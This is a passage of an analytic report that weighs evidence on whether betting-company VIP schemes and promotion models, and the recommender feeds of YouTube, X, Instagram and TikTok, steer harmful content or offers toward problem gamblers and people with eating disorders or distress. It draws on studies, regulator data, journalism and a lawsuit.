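The recommender has amplified a topic if, for example, the topic's expected share for someone is 25% but it makes up 50% of what they consume. The opposite happened with extreme topics. Users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose them, and on average no group, including those who started on the far right, chose them more often than its expected share. The same system therefore appears to lead accounts toward extremism when they click on anything, but to hold them back slightly when they click on what they want.

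The result depends on how few people want the content, whatever its politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say it could apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. It could therefore apply to posts about self-harm or extreme dieting, which most people scroll past. An audit account that lingers on every such post reveals what the feed would show a person who behaved that way, but not how many people do.

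The simulation's benchmark is a weak reassurance for vulnerable users, though, because it measures value by what a person tends to pick, whether or not they want it on reflection. Someone with an eating disorder might pick diet videos 40% of the time from a full catalogue. A feed that held the figure to 35% would count as reducing their exposure, but it might still make them ill.

### How earlier recommendations shape later choices

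The simulation also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. Its designers acknowledge this and suggest that models in which the recommender shapes preferences could help explain its effects. Critics of the self-selection view rely on this possibility. If a feed introduced someone to the content they now search for, it partly caused those searches.

A feed algorithm can change whom people choose to follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. They saw either X's algorithmic feed or posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more likely to follow conservative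 activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been nine percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. An observer who saw only those chronological feeds would have concluded that these users had chosen the extra posts themselves.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the process. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed kept following the same kinds of accounts, and their political views did not change measurably. The two groups had originally picked their own feeds, so personality differences could explain some of this asymmetry. The experiment also concerned politics, and neither switch significantly affected users' well-being. But a brief influence can become a lasting list of followed accounts whatever the subject. If a teenager followed six diet accounts because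 a feed suggested them, a year later those accounts would look like the teenager's own choice.

### Three tests that separate the explanations

The two views make different predictions about three questions.

Researchers can test this view by checking whether a company treats vulnerable users differently from other equally heavy users. Suppose 40 customers each lost $5,000 last year, and a questionnaire identifies 20 of them as problem gamblers. If the company sent bonuses to 12 of the problem gamblers and only 6 of the others, the amount they lost cannot explain the difference. If it sent bonuses to 9 in each group, self-selection looks more likely. Because earlier bonuses may have raised some customers' losses, researchers should match customers on what they spent before their first offer. They would need both questionnaire scores and the company's record of its offers, and FanDuel provided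 neither in its answers to Congress.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested what YouTube's recommendations add to users' own choices. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top suggestion beside the video, one chose a random suggestion from that list, and one chose a random suggestion from the homepage.

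The accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers, which favours self-selection. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the list beside the video after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. If feeds treat distressing content similarly, people trying to stop watching it may keep encountering it.

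Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran the tests in 2023, after YouTube had changed its recommender to reduce borderline content. They used only desktop viewing histories and measured politics rather than distress. They also attributed any difference between the real person's viewing and the recommendations to preference, although earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference.

**Does concentration fall when personalization is removed?** In the earlier example, vulnerable users accounted for 17% of hours on an app with no personalization. Suppose personalization had raised their use from 10 hours a week to 16 and left everyone else's at one hour. Their share would be about 25%, and switching personalization off should return it to 17%. Self-selection would account for that 17%, and personalization for the difference of nearly eight points.

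Evidence of this kind is scarce. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), a study of recommender systems, notes that experiments on live platforms are usually short and subject to the platforms' policies, while simulations depend on their assumptions. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a simulation to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they replaced the platform's feed with a chronological one, retweeting fell slightly and each user's attention spread over more accounts. The platform's feed had therefore concentrated attention on fewer accounts. The simulation did not identify vulnerable users, so it cannot show whether the feed also concentrated use among them.

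The results from X suggest that an experiment that switches off personalization for existing users could understate its effect. If habits kept the vulnerable users at 14 hours a week, their share would fall only from about 25% to 22%, and researchers would detect less than a third of personalization's effect. A better experiment would randomly assign new users to a personalized or an unpersonalized version on the day they join, before the system can influence their choices.

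## Gambling: who pays, and whom the operators pursue

Betting companies record every deposit and bet, and many choose individual customers for special treatment. This makes gambling a good industry for studying whether companies pursue vulnerable people or only people who spend a lot. Most of the records are private, so the public evidence comes from a regulator's data, surveys, journalists and lawsuits.

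### How a VIP scheme works

An operator first ranks its customers by how much they deposit, stake or lose. A customer can lose heavily one month through bad luck and win the next, so casinos have long used expected loss, which is the amount a customer stakes multiplied by the operator's margin on those bets. Suppose the margin is 5% on a single match and 20% on a parlay, a bet that pays out only if several predictions all come true. A customer who stakes $10,000 then has an expected loss of $500 on single matches or $2,000 on parlays. A scheme that rewards expected loss treats the parlay bettor as four times as valuable. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) reports that customers in the DraftKings scheme also climb its ranks faster the riskier their bets are.

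Customers near the top of the ranking get an invitation and an account manager, whom American companies call a host. DraftKings rewards its VIPs with steak dinners, courtside seats and exclusive trips. FanDuel has sent VIPs 30 personal videos from athletes and entertainers, and three members of Congress want copies of them all (Tupikova, 2026, *Lawmakers Demand FanDuel Hand Over the 30 Celebrity Videos*).

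Many operators give bonuses to customers who have lost money. An operator might return 10% of a week's net losses as betting credit. A customer who loses $2,000 then receives $200, and one who loses $200 receives $20. If the $200 brings back someone who would otherwise have stopped for the month, and that person deposits and loses another $1,000, the operator gains at least $800. If the customer would have deposited the $1,000 anyway, the operator has given up as much as $200 without gaining anything from it. Either way, the customers who lost the most that week receive the largest credits, at a time when they are likely to feel a strong urge to win the money back.

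Most schemes also have tiers, which customers reach by betting enough within a set period and lose if they later bet less. If a tier requires $50,000 in stakes each quarter, a customer who has reached $46,000 with a week left needs to stake another $4,000. At a 5% margin, that costs $200 on average, which may look cheap compared with courtside seats, but the customer could lose most of the $4,000.

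Credits for losses and rewards for higher stakes favour people who chase losses and increase their betting, even if their designers thought only about revenue.

### The British figures of 2020

Britain's Gambling Commission released the best-known figures on VIP schemes in January 2020, after a freedom of information request by *The Guardian*. They cover nine unnamed operators. In the most extreme case, VIPs were 2% of customers and made 83% of deposits, according to the Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. The average VIP there deposited about 240 times as much as the average customer outside the scheme.

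The consultancy Regulus Partners, in an article for SBC News, called the 83% figure "a little suspect". The figure did not appear in the newspaper's own graph of the data. Regulus calculated that, on average, the top 3% of customers made 34% of deposits. On those numbers, a VIP deposits about 17 times as much as another customer, rather than 240 times as much. Two other operators got between 60% and 80% of their deposits from the top 5%, so the company in the extreme case was not the only one that depended on a small group.

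Regulus also argued that such concentration is normal. It made the fair point that customer totals include many people who bet only once or twice a year, on the Grand National or an England football match. If they are half of an operator's customers, a VIP group that is 3% of all customers is 6% of the regular ones.

Regulus's comparison with income tax is weaker. The top 1% of British income tax payers provide 28% of receipts and the top 5% provide 49%, so Regulus described the VIP data as closely in line with the distribution of tax. But the law makes people with higher incomes pay more tax, whereas nothing ensures that the customers who deposit most also earn most. Regulus accepted that what matters is whether VIPs can afford their losses, and that the data could not show this.

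The Gambling Commission's report also estimated that 3,760 of about 47,000 VIPs, or 8%, were likely to be problem gamblers. It extrapolated this figure from a small sample of VIPs who had taken a screening test. News reports described the rate as 11 times that of the wider public, which implies a public rate of about 0.7%. Regulus objected that VIPs should be compared with other online gamblers instead of the public, because all VIPs are gamblers by definition. The choice of comparison group changes the ratio greatly.

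| Comparison group | Share who are problem gamblers | VIP rate divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| General public | about 0.7% | 11 |
| Online sports bettors | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| Online casino players | 8.5% | 0.9 |

The figure of 11 is not a concentration ratio because it compares VIPs with the general public. On these numbers, a company with both sports and casino customers would have a ratio between 0.9 and 2.2. Regulus preferred the casino figure because casino customers, like VIPs, tend to play regularly. That figure is a narrower comparison, between VIPs and other people who gamble a lot, and in this sample VIPs were not more likely to have a gambling problem.

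However, the sample may be misleading. Customers who fear losing their accounts have a reason to understate their problems on a questionnaire, and VIPs have the most to lose. If the true rate among VIPs were 17% and the casino figure were right, the ratio would be 2 rather than 0.9. The sample is too small to rule this out.

Seven in ten of the Gambling Commission's enforcement cases against online operators involved VIPs or very large spenders, a point that Regulus called fair. The cases show that operators often failed to protect these customers, but they don't measure how often operators failed to protect others, since regulators may look first where the sums are largest. The Commission tightened its rules on VIP schemes later in 2020. However, VIPs made up only about 2.3% of all online problem gamblers, so nearly all problem gamblers were outside the schemes and were treated as ordinary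 customers.

### How much revenue comes from people with gambling problems

A company can depend on VIPs without depending on problem gamblers. At the average operator in the British data, VIPs made 34% of deposits. If 8% of those VIPs were problem gamblers and deposited as much as the others, they made less than 3% of all deposits. At the operator where VIPs made the largest share of deposits, the figure would be less than 7%. Problem gamblers could account for a larger share only if those in the VIP scheme deposited more than other VIPs, or if those outside it made a large share of the remaining deposits.

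Surveys suggest that people with gambling problems provide a disproportionate share of gambling revenue. Researchers ask a sample of people how much they spend on gambling, screen them for gambling problems, and calculate what share of the total spending comes from those who screen positive. Gemini Research used this method in *Impacts of Legalized Gambling in Connecticut* (2024), a report for the state. It estimated that adults with a gambling problem, fewer than 2% of all adults, provided about half of the revenue from sports betting.

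Older estimates from elsewhere are also high. Williams and Wood, in *The Proportion of Ontario Gambling Revenue Derived from Problem Gamblers* (2007), asked people to keep spending diaries because memory is unreliable. Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's advisory body, drew on several surveys for *Gambling* (2010). A House of Lords committee gave a figure for Britain in *Gambling Harm: Time for Action* (2020), but it included people who were only at risk of developing a problem.

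| Place | Type of gambling | Whose spending counts | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2024 | Sports betting | People with a gambling problem | About half |
| Australia, 2010 | Gaming machines | Problem gamblers | About 40%, with a range of roughly 20% to 60% |
| Ontario, 2007 | All forms | Moderate and severe problem gamblers | Just over a third |
| Britain, 2020 | All forms | Problem gamblers and people at risk | 60% of profits |

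The four figures don't all measure the same thing. Including people at risk raises the share, and a lottery that millions of people play occasionally will depend less on problem gamblers than a slot machine does.

Small samples make each estimate uncertain. Suppose a survey reaches 5,000 adults, 90 of whom have a gambling problem, and 40 of those 90 bet on sports. The whole sample reports losing $1 million on sports betting, and these 40 people account for half of it. If one of the 40 overstated their losses by $100,000, the group's correct share is 44%, not 50%.

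People also forget or hide what they lose, and this can bias the result in either direction. If the 40 problem gamblers reported only half of their losses and everyone else reported accurately, the true share would be 67%. If the 40 reported accurately and everyone else reported only half, it would be 33%. Diaries reduce memory errors but depend on honest entries, and keeping one may make people gamble less.

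By contrast, account data such as the British VIP figures record each deposit exactly, but they seldom include a screening score and omit what the customer spends with other companies. A better method is to screen a random sample of an operator's customers and link the scores to their accounts.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible if problem gamblers spend several times as much as other customers. If 8% of an operator's customers have a gambling problem and they provide a third of its revenue, each of them spends nearly six times as much as the average customer without one. That difference is plausible because problem gambling is partly defined by betting more than one can afford. It also gives the company a financial reason not to look too closely at who its highest-spending customers are, but it does not show whether the company did anything to cause the spending.

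### A reporter's test

About a quarter of people with active sportsbook accounts told the Siena Research Institute in 2026 that they had lost enough on a bet to have trouble meeting their financial obligations. *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026) cites that survey and describes ProPublica's test of whether betting apps restrain people who are losing control. For ten weeks during the basketball play-offs, Jake Pearson imitated a problem gambler on DraftKings and FanDuel with more than $20,000 of the newsroom's money. He raised his stakes, bet at all hours and placed larger bets after losses.

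Pearson lost $10,000 on DraftKings. He had usually bet about $40, but came to bet $1,500 on a game. During a two-hour session in which he placed 64 bets on French Open tennis, the app offered to boost his profits if he bet on more of it. In a single weekend he played 500 rounds of blackjack, about half of all the bets he made in the test.

DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme about a week in, the day after he lost $1,800. He had lost thousands of dollars by the time he saw his first safer-gambling message. Pearson and Alcantara report that DraftKings sent the message because the law required it, not because his betting had triggered it. He dismissed it by pressing a button marked "I Understand".

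Pearson later turned on some of the app's own tools for slowing down, but the app's design and promotions still encouraged him to bet more. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) describes the consequences of that finding. Ohio's regulators have proposed limits on advertising to customers who use such tools. Louisiana's gaming board, citing the test among other reports, gave DraftKings a four-month permit while it investigates, instead of renewing the company's licence for five years.

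One account shows that a customer can chase losses on DraftKings for a week and get a VIP invitation before that behaviour prompts any warning. If the company has a rule against inviting such customers, the rule did not work in this case.

A single test cannot show how often this happens. If DraftKings invited only one in twenty customers who bet as Pearson did, the test would still have a 5% chance of producing an invitation. It also cannot show whether DraftKings sent the invitation because of the loss chasing or only because of the size of the losses.

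To separate the two, testers could lose $1,800 on each of 40 accounts within a week, chasing losses on 20 and betting steadily on the other 20. They could then compare how many invitations each group received. The experiment would cost $72,000 and would not include anyone with a gambling disorder.

### A customer's two years

In December 2026 ProPublica published the story of Joe Early, a restaurant manager in his twenties who wagered more than $1 million on DraftKings over two years and lost more than $100,000. He also lost his home, jobs and relationships. During that time he reached "diamond", the second-highest VIP tier. In the spring of 2025 the company let him shoot baskets on the Boston Celtics' home court and have dinner with former players. He is now in recovery.

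Early lost roughly a tenth of what he staked. That is about twice the rate for a standard American bet on the margin of victory, which costs the customer about 4.5% on average. Bad luck could explain the difference, as could a preference for the riskier bets that earn VIP status faster.

A DraftKings representative invited Early to try the VIP programme three times shortly after he joined. He says the prospect of free money was intoxicating when he was always short of cash to gamble with. He then bet more to reach the diamond tier. If his account of this sequence is right, the scheme caused some of the betting it rewarded, rather than only attracting people who already bet heavily. But he is looking back on an addiction, and nobody can know how he would have gambled without the invitations.

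As his betting escalated, Early crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify potential problem gamblers, according to Pearson and colleagues. The company therefore had a warning sign, but it continued to reward him. This does not prove deliberate targeting, because the staff who gave him the perks may not have known he had crossed the thresholds or may not have taken it seriously.

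DraftKings replied that it had sent Early hundreds of responsible gaming messages, a number ProPublica put at nearly 300. Early doesn't remember them interrupting his betting, and gave one possible reason: "You're getting pummeled with promos at the same time." Three hundred messages over two years is about 12 a month, while the plaintiff in the class action against DraftKings says he received at least about 70 messages from the company in roughly 30 days. The comparison is rough because they are different customers, but it suggests that a warning could easily get lost.

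The company has also defended the programme as a whole, and its executives describe responsible gaming as integral to their long-term success. In its November reply to Congress, Mitic reports, DraftKings supported its denial of targeting problem gamblers by citing checks by hosts and limits on its use of AI. Early's case does not disprove that denial, but it raises doubts about whether the checks work, since a customer who had exceeded the company's own warning thresholds was still collecting rewards.

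### The lawsuit over the promotion model

Hosts can look after only a small number of customers, but the model at issue in *Vest v. DraftKings*, the proposed class action filed on 30 September 2026, could score everyone who played in the online casino. The complaint alleges that the company began building the model in mid-2023 and started on similar models for sports betting around the same time. The complaint draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos, presentations and messages.

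The legal claim is based on DraftKings' privacy notices, which say that the company may use customers' information "to assess whether you are responsibly playing". The plaintiff, a West Virginia man who says he gambles thousands of dollars a year with DraftKings, argues that this is part of the agreement customers accept when they sign up. He alleges that the company used the information instead to find people likely to keep losing and give them more reasons to bet. He wants DraftKings to stop, pay damages and return money that customers paid after it targeted them.

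No court has ruled on the allegations or certified a class. When Levine described the case in early October, DraftKings had not yet had a chance to respond in court. Outside court, the company denies targeting likely losers.

The claim depends on what DraftKings promised and how it used the data, so the plaintiff could win without proving that anyone with a gambling disorder received extra promotions. A victory would do little to settle whether the model favoured vulnerable people. The case could still help answer that question if it forces the company to disclose its scores and experiments.

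The plaintiff alleges in the complaint that DraftKings sent him offers such as profit boosts when he went a few days without betting. According to Defector, a former FanDuel employee alleged to CBS News that FanDuel used customer data to target people who were taking a break and entice them back. The former employee also recalled colleagues saying of problem gamblers that "we don't want to slow them down". In response, the president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, said that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel lets customers set their own limits on bets and deposits.

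Retailers often send offers to lapsed customers, and these can increase spending substantially because someone who has stopped might otherwise spend nothing. But a gambling operator cannot tell from its logs whether a customer is on holiday or trying to quit. A rule that sends the best offers to formerly heavy bettors who have gone quiet will reach many people who are trying to quit, when an offer could do the most damage. Problem gamblers are rare among all customers, but that is little guide to how common they are in this group.

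### Selection by spending or by vulnerability

The three tests that separate targeting from self-selection give uneven results for gambling.

Regulus observed that British VIPs had about the same rate of problem gambling as online casino players generally, which is the nearest thing to evidence comparing equally heavy gamblers. This favours selection by spending, but the sample was small and the VIP schemes mostly relied on how much people deposited, so the finding may not apply to DraftKings' elasticity score.

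DraftKings came close to having the data for one way to check its claim that it does not target problem gamblers. With scores from both the elasticity model and the model for predicting gambling problems, an analyst could have grouped customers with similar past losses and checked whether those at higher risk got higher elasticity scores. But the company shelved the risk model, and former employees told the *Times* that it had shelved two other similar projects.

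Betting companies run randomized experiments on their offers, but they measure the effect on revenue and have not published separate results for people with gambling problems. The main evidence that offers affect these people more is therefore testimony like Early's. Such testimony is credible as a description of how a tier or a bonus can encourage someone to bet, but journalists looking for these stories choose customers who responded to offers, so it doesn't show how common that response is.

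The older surveys offer a partial answer to what would happen if operators removed personalization altogether. When the Productivity Commission reported in 2010, Australia's gaming machines were mostly in pubs and clubs. They did not learn from each player's history or send late-night bonuses, yet problem gamblers provided about 40% of the money. The Ontario diaries also predate machine-learned promotions.

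This is good evidence that self-selection, together with the design of the games, can account for much of the concentration in revenue. It doesn't show that the design is blameless, because manufacturers built those machines to keep people playing. It also doesn't show how much personalized offers have added since. Connecticut's figure of about half is higher than Australia's 40%, but it is for a different product and is well within the Australian range of uncertainty.

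## Social media feeds: what vulnerable users are shown

Social media platforms give every user a feed, whereas betting companies choose which customers get a bonus. On a feed, concentration therefore means that vulnerable users see more of the material likely to harm them, even if they spend no more time on it than anyone else. The best evidence concerns eating disorders and distress on Instagram and TikTok, and comes from Meta's own research, viewing records that users shared, and artificial accounts.

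### Meta's study of teenagers

During the 2023–24 school year, researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app. They then manually sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. Meta kept the results internal, but Reuters reported them in October 2025 in *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

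The researchers looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content. These posts prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram does not ban them. They made up 10.5% of the content shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of the content shown to the others.

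Those 223 teenagers were 19% of the sample. If every teenager saw the same number of posts, the 223 received about 43% of the eating disorder adjacent posts, a little over twice their share of the sample.

They also saw more posts that Meta classifies as "mature themes", "risky behavior", "harm & cruelty" and "suffering". These posts made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the other teenagers. An interest in dieting would not explain why a teenager sees more fight videos. Teenagers who feel bad may linger on all kinds of upsetting posts, or the recommender may have learned that people who watch one kind tend to watch the others.

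Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish which way the causation ran, and that teenagers who felt bad about their bodies might be seeking the posts out. Their survey also asked about feelings after using Instagram, so it did not pick out teenagers who were vulnerable beforehand. A teenager with no earlier trouble might have started to feel bad after their feed filled up with such posts because friends were watching them. That teenager would be counted among the 223, even though the feed had helped to create the vulnerability.

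Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust. She said it supported the idea that vulnerable teenagers "are being profiled by Instagram and fed more harmful content", and pointed out that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than from searches. Her point about the feed counts against the suggestion that these teenagers searched for the posts, but it doesn't rule out that they lingered on the posts once they appeared. The word "profiled" also goes beyond the evidence if it means that Instagram had inferred how they felt about their bodies.

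Meta seems unlikely to have deliberately targeted users with sensitive content. Its screening tools were built to catch posts that break its rules, and they missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, so staff could hardly have aimed those posts at anyone. A recommender can work without labels that identify sensitive posts, but without them Meta had no easy way to rank those posts lower.

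Parents, paediatricians and Meta's own advisory council on eating disorders had urged the company to show teenagers less of this content. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study was proof of Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer products. He said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers see since July 2025. Such a cut can leave the disparity unchanged. If Meta halved eating disorder adjacent posts for everyone, the two shares would fall to about 5.3% and 1.7%, but the vulnerable group would still see three times as much.

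### Viewing records from people with eating disorders

Selecting participants by diagnosis avoids the problem with Meta's survey question. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with 49 healthy people. Participants handed over their records of what TikTok had shown them, a method called data donation. The records covered one month and 1.03 million videos.

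The researchers picked out four kinds of video and modelled how likely TikTok was to show each kind to people in the two groups. A psychotherapist's article, *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, quotes the results from the study's abstract.

| Kind of video | Extra delivery to people with eating disorders | As a multiple of delivery to healthy users |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
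| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| "Toxic" eating disorder videos, similar to pro-anorexia material | +4,343% | 44 |

The last figure is so large partly because healthy users see almost none of these videos. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), a later study that also used a month of records from 42 people with eating disorders, found that pro-eating-disorder videos averaged 1.2% of what TikTok delivered to them. If healthy users' share were one forty-fourth of that, they would see about one such video in 3,700. The comparison is rough because the later study searched for a wider range of hashtags.

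Even among the patients, the average describes few people well. Videos promoting the illness made up 0.3% of the feed or less for half of them, but 20% for one person. A moderator who looked only at a typical patient's feed would find little to worry about and would miss that person.

The two groups in the 2024 study used TikTok about equally, though the patients found it harder to stop. Ranking users by hours would therefore not have identified the patients. This differs from gambling, where the people with the most serious problems also tend to spend the most.

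### What "likes" reveal about self-selection

To test whether patients' own choices explained what they were shown, the 2024 study modelled how likely users were to "like" each kind of video and how likely TikTok was to deliver it. TikTok was more than four times as likely to deliver dieting videos to patients as to healthy users, but patients were only slightly more likely to like them. A like is a deliberate action, so it is a reasonable sign of what someone wants more of. If patients had filled their own feeds by liking dieting videos, the difference in likes should have been much larger.

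This is evidence against the simplest form of self-selection, but self-selection could still explain the skewed feeds in two ways. People may watch videos about starving themselves and avoid liking them out of shame. A small difference in response can also grow into a large difference in delivery. Suppose patients respond to dieting videos 10% more often than other users, and TikTok increases delivery in proportion each time it updates its estimates. After 15 updates, the patients would be getting about four times as many dieting videos as other users.

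*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a review of the research, suggests that the feed responds mainly to passive signals such as watch time. A healthy user might swipe away from a calorie-counting video after two seconds, while someone with anorexia might watch all thirty. TikTok records both times, even though neither user presses anything. If this is right, patients cannot clean up their feeds just by withholding likes. The review recommends blocking accounts or marking videos as "not interested", though nobody has tested how well that works.

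It is harder to say whether watching a video for a long time counts as choosing it. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 British women aged 18 to 25 with experience of an eating disorder or disordered eating. The interviewers had not planned to ask about TikTok's algorithm, but the women kept bringing it up. They described a strong urge, which the researchers called "morbid curiosity", to watch eating disorder videos they felt were bad for them. One said of such a video, "You know you shouldn't, but you do", and added that afterwards she got "more and more and more".

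This is close to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an impulsive self keeps watching after the considered self has had enough. The user selects the videos only in the narrow sense that she watches them. Her illness is part of the reason she cannot look away, yet the feed shows her more such videos as if she had asked for them. The women had volunteered through eating disorder charities, so their accounts are evidence that this happens but cannot be used to estimate how often.

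Other research finds influence in both directions. According to the review, a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos, consistent with the self-selection view. *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) linked engagement with appearance and eating videos to receiving more recommendations for them, suggesting that users' engagement also influences what they are shown.

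### Recovery videos and harm

People who look for help can also be shown harmful material. *Blurring the Boundaries* examined 250 TikTok posts with hashtags about recovering from an eating disorder and found that half contained something likely to reinforce one, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures of weight change. In the 42 patients' feeds, those who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both counts ranked the patients in the same order, and it was 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of videos each patient watched.

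A recommender that learns from engagement could easily produce this, since the same people stop to watch both kinds. The correlation doesn't show that one leads to the other, because some creators put both kinds of hashtag on the same post and some patients may look for both. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults who had gone to social media for recovery content but kept seeing weight-loss and beauty posts.

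How much damage the videos do is less certain. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles on TikTok, body image and eating disorders. In several experiments, people who watched fitness, dieting or thin-ideal videos felt worse about their bodies immediately afterwards. Videos that played down the importance of appearance had the opposite effect. The review found only two studies that followed people over time, so it is still unknown whether months of such viewing make an eating disorder worse.

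The two studies of donated records had different results on a related point. In the 2024 study, people whose feeds leaned further towards the four kinds of video had more severe symptoms. In the 2026 study, the share of pro-eating-disorder videos in a patient's feed had almost no relationship with severity. The later study had only 42 people, so it could reliably detect only a fairly strong link. It also compared patients only with one another. A comparison that includes healthy people will show a link between symptoms and feeds if patients' feeds differ from healthy people's, even if the sickest patients see no more of the videos than other patients do.

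### Accounts that differ only in what they watch

Donated records come from people whose feeds already reflect years of their choices. To isolate the platform's response, researchers can use new accounts and control everything the accounts do. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) used this method on TikTok with 30 accounts from 1 to 7 January 2026.

On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help, using phrases such as "depression help". Every account watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds each and never searched again. It then scrolled through 40 videos a day in its main feed, and a language model used screenshots to classify whether each video concerned mental health.

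"Engaged" accounts then watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and swiped away from everything else after about seven. "Avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything. TikTok showed the accounts 8,727 videos in all.

| Behaviour after the search | Mental health share after a distress search | Mental health share after a help search |
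|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45% | 45% |
| Passive | 20% | 16% |
| Avoidant | 13% | 11% |

Watching for twenty-five extra seconds per video was enough to make the engaged accounts' feeds differ from the rest. On the first day, all the accounts saw similar levels of mental health videos. From the second day, the avoidant and passive accounts saw far fewer, while the engaged accounts saw more and more until the level steadied.

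The wording of the search affected the mix of videos more than the amount. Engaged accounts that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while engaged accounts that had asked for help got more supportive ones. Potentially harmful videos still made up about 18% of everything shown to the engaged accounts that had asked for help, compared with 27% for those that had expressed distress. This category includes videos that encourage self-diagnosis or dismiss real distress with cheerful slogans, as well as some about suicide and self-harm.

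Jamie and colleagues also conclude that one search has a lasting effect on the feed, because even the avoidant accounts kept seeing mental health videos. This is the weakest part of the study, since the language model's mistakes could explain the result. The researchers had told the model to flag unclear cases. In a check of 100 videos against a person's judgement, it missed no mental health videos, but only 63% of those it flagged were about mental health. It flagged about 25% of all the videos in the audit. If 37% of those flags were mistakes, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the videos on other subjects. It would therefore flag about 11% of the videos in a feed with no mental health videos, which is roughly the share it flagged for the avoidant accounts.

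The audit also had no accounts that skipped the search, so nobody knows what a new user would have seen that week without searching. The main difference, between engaged and passive accounts, remains despite both problems. With the same correction, the engaged accounts' share falls from 45% to about 38%, and the passive accounts' share to between 6% and 10%. The difference between supportive and harmful videos is less certain because the model was worse at telling those apart.

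### Why audit results go out of date

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine months of working time trying to repeat two earlier audits of the platform. The code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. Old scripts failed because TikTok's pages had changed, and about a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements. TikTok banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

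Some of the results the replication did produce contradicted the earlier audits, which had found that following a creator influenced the feed most and that watching a video had a weaker effect. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect, especially when an account watched the same video several times. TikTok may have changed its algorithm in the roughly three years between the studies. But in one of the older designs, accounts also watched a smaller part of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos, which would have hidden the effect of watching.

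The new results also have a flaw. When the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their bot accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website, but actions taken in the phone app did appear in the data. The recommender may therefore never have received the bots' likes, which could explain why watching mattered more.

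Random variation also makes the results harder to interpret. Two accounts that did exactly the same things at the same time shared only about 10% of their hashtags, compared with 35% in one of the original audits. Jamie and colleagues had five accounts for each combination of search and behaviour. The gap between 45% and 12% is too wide to be luck, but chance could explain the gap between 20% and 16%.

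The choice of measure can also change whether location appears to have a large or moderate effect on feeds. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. By a looser measure that counted any match, similarity was around 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

Some of the scenarios gave the same results when the researchers repeated them soon afterwards, so audits can be reliable over short periods, but their results may go out of date. The 45% figure describes new American accounts in one week of January 2026, and TikTok could have changed it by February. The direction of the effect has lasted better, since all of these audits found that watching a kind of video leads the feed to show more of it.

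### Attention or vulnerability

Each method provides something the others lack. Outsiders can also download posts in bulk through a platform's programming interface, but this reveals only what people have published, not what the algorithm shows to whom.

| Method | Identifies vulnerable people | Controls what users do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey matched with posts seen | Partly, from their own answers | No | The feed may have caused the answers |
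| Data donation | Yes, from a diagnosis | No | Small samples, with unknown earlier choices |
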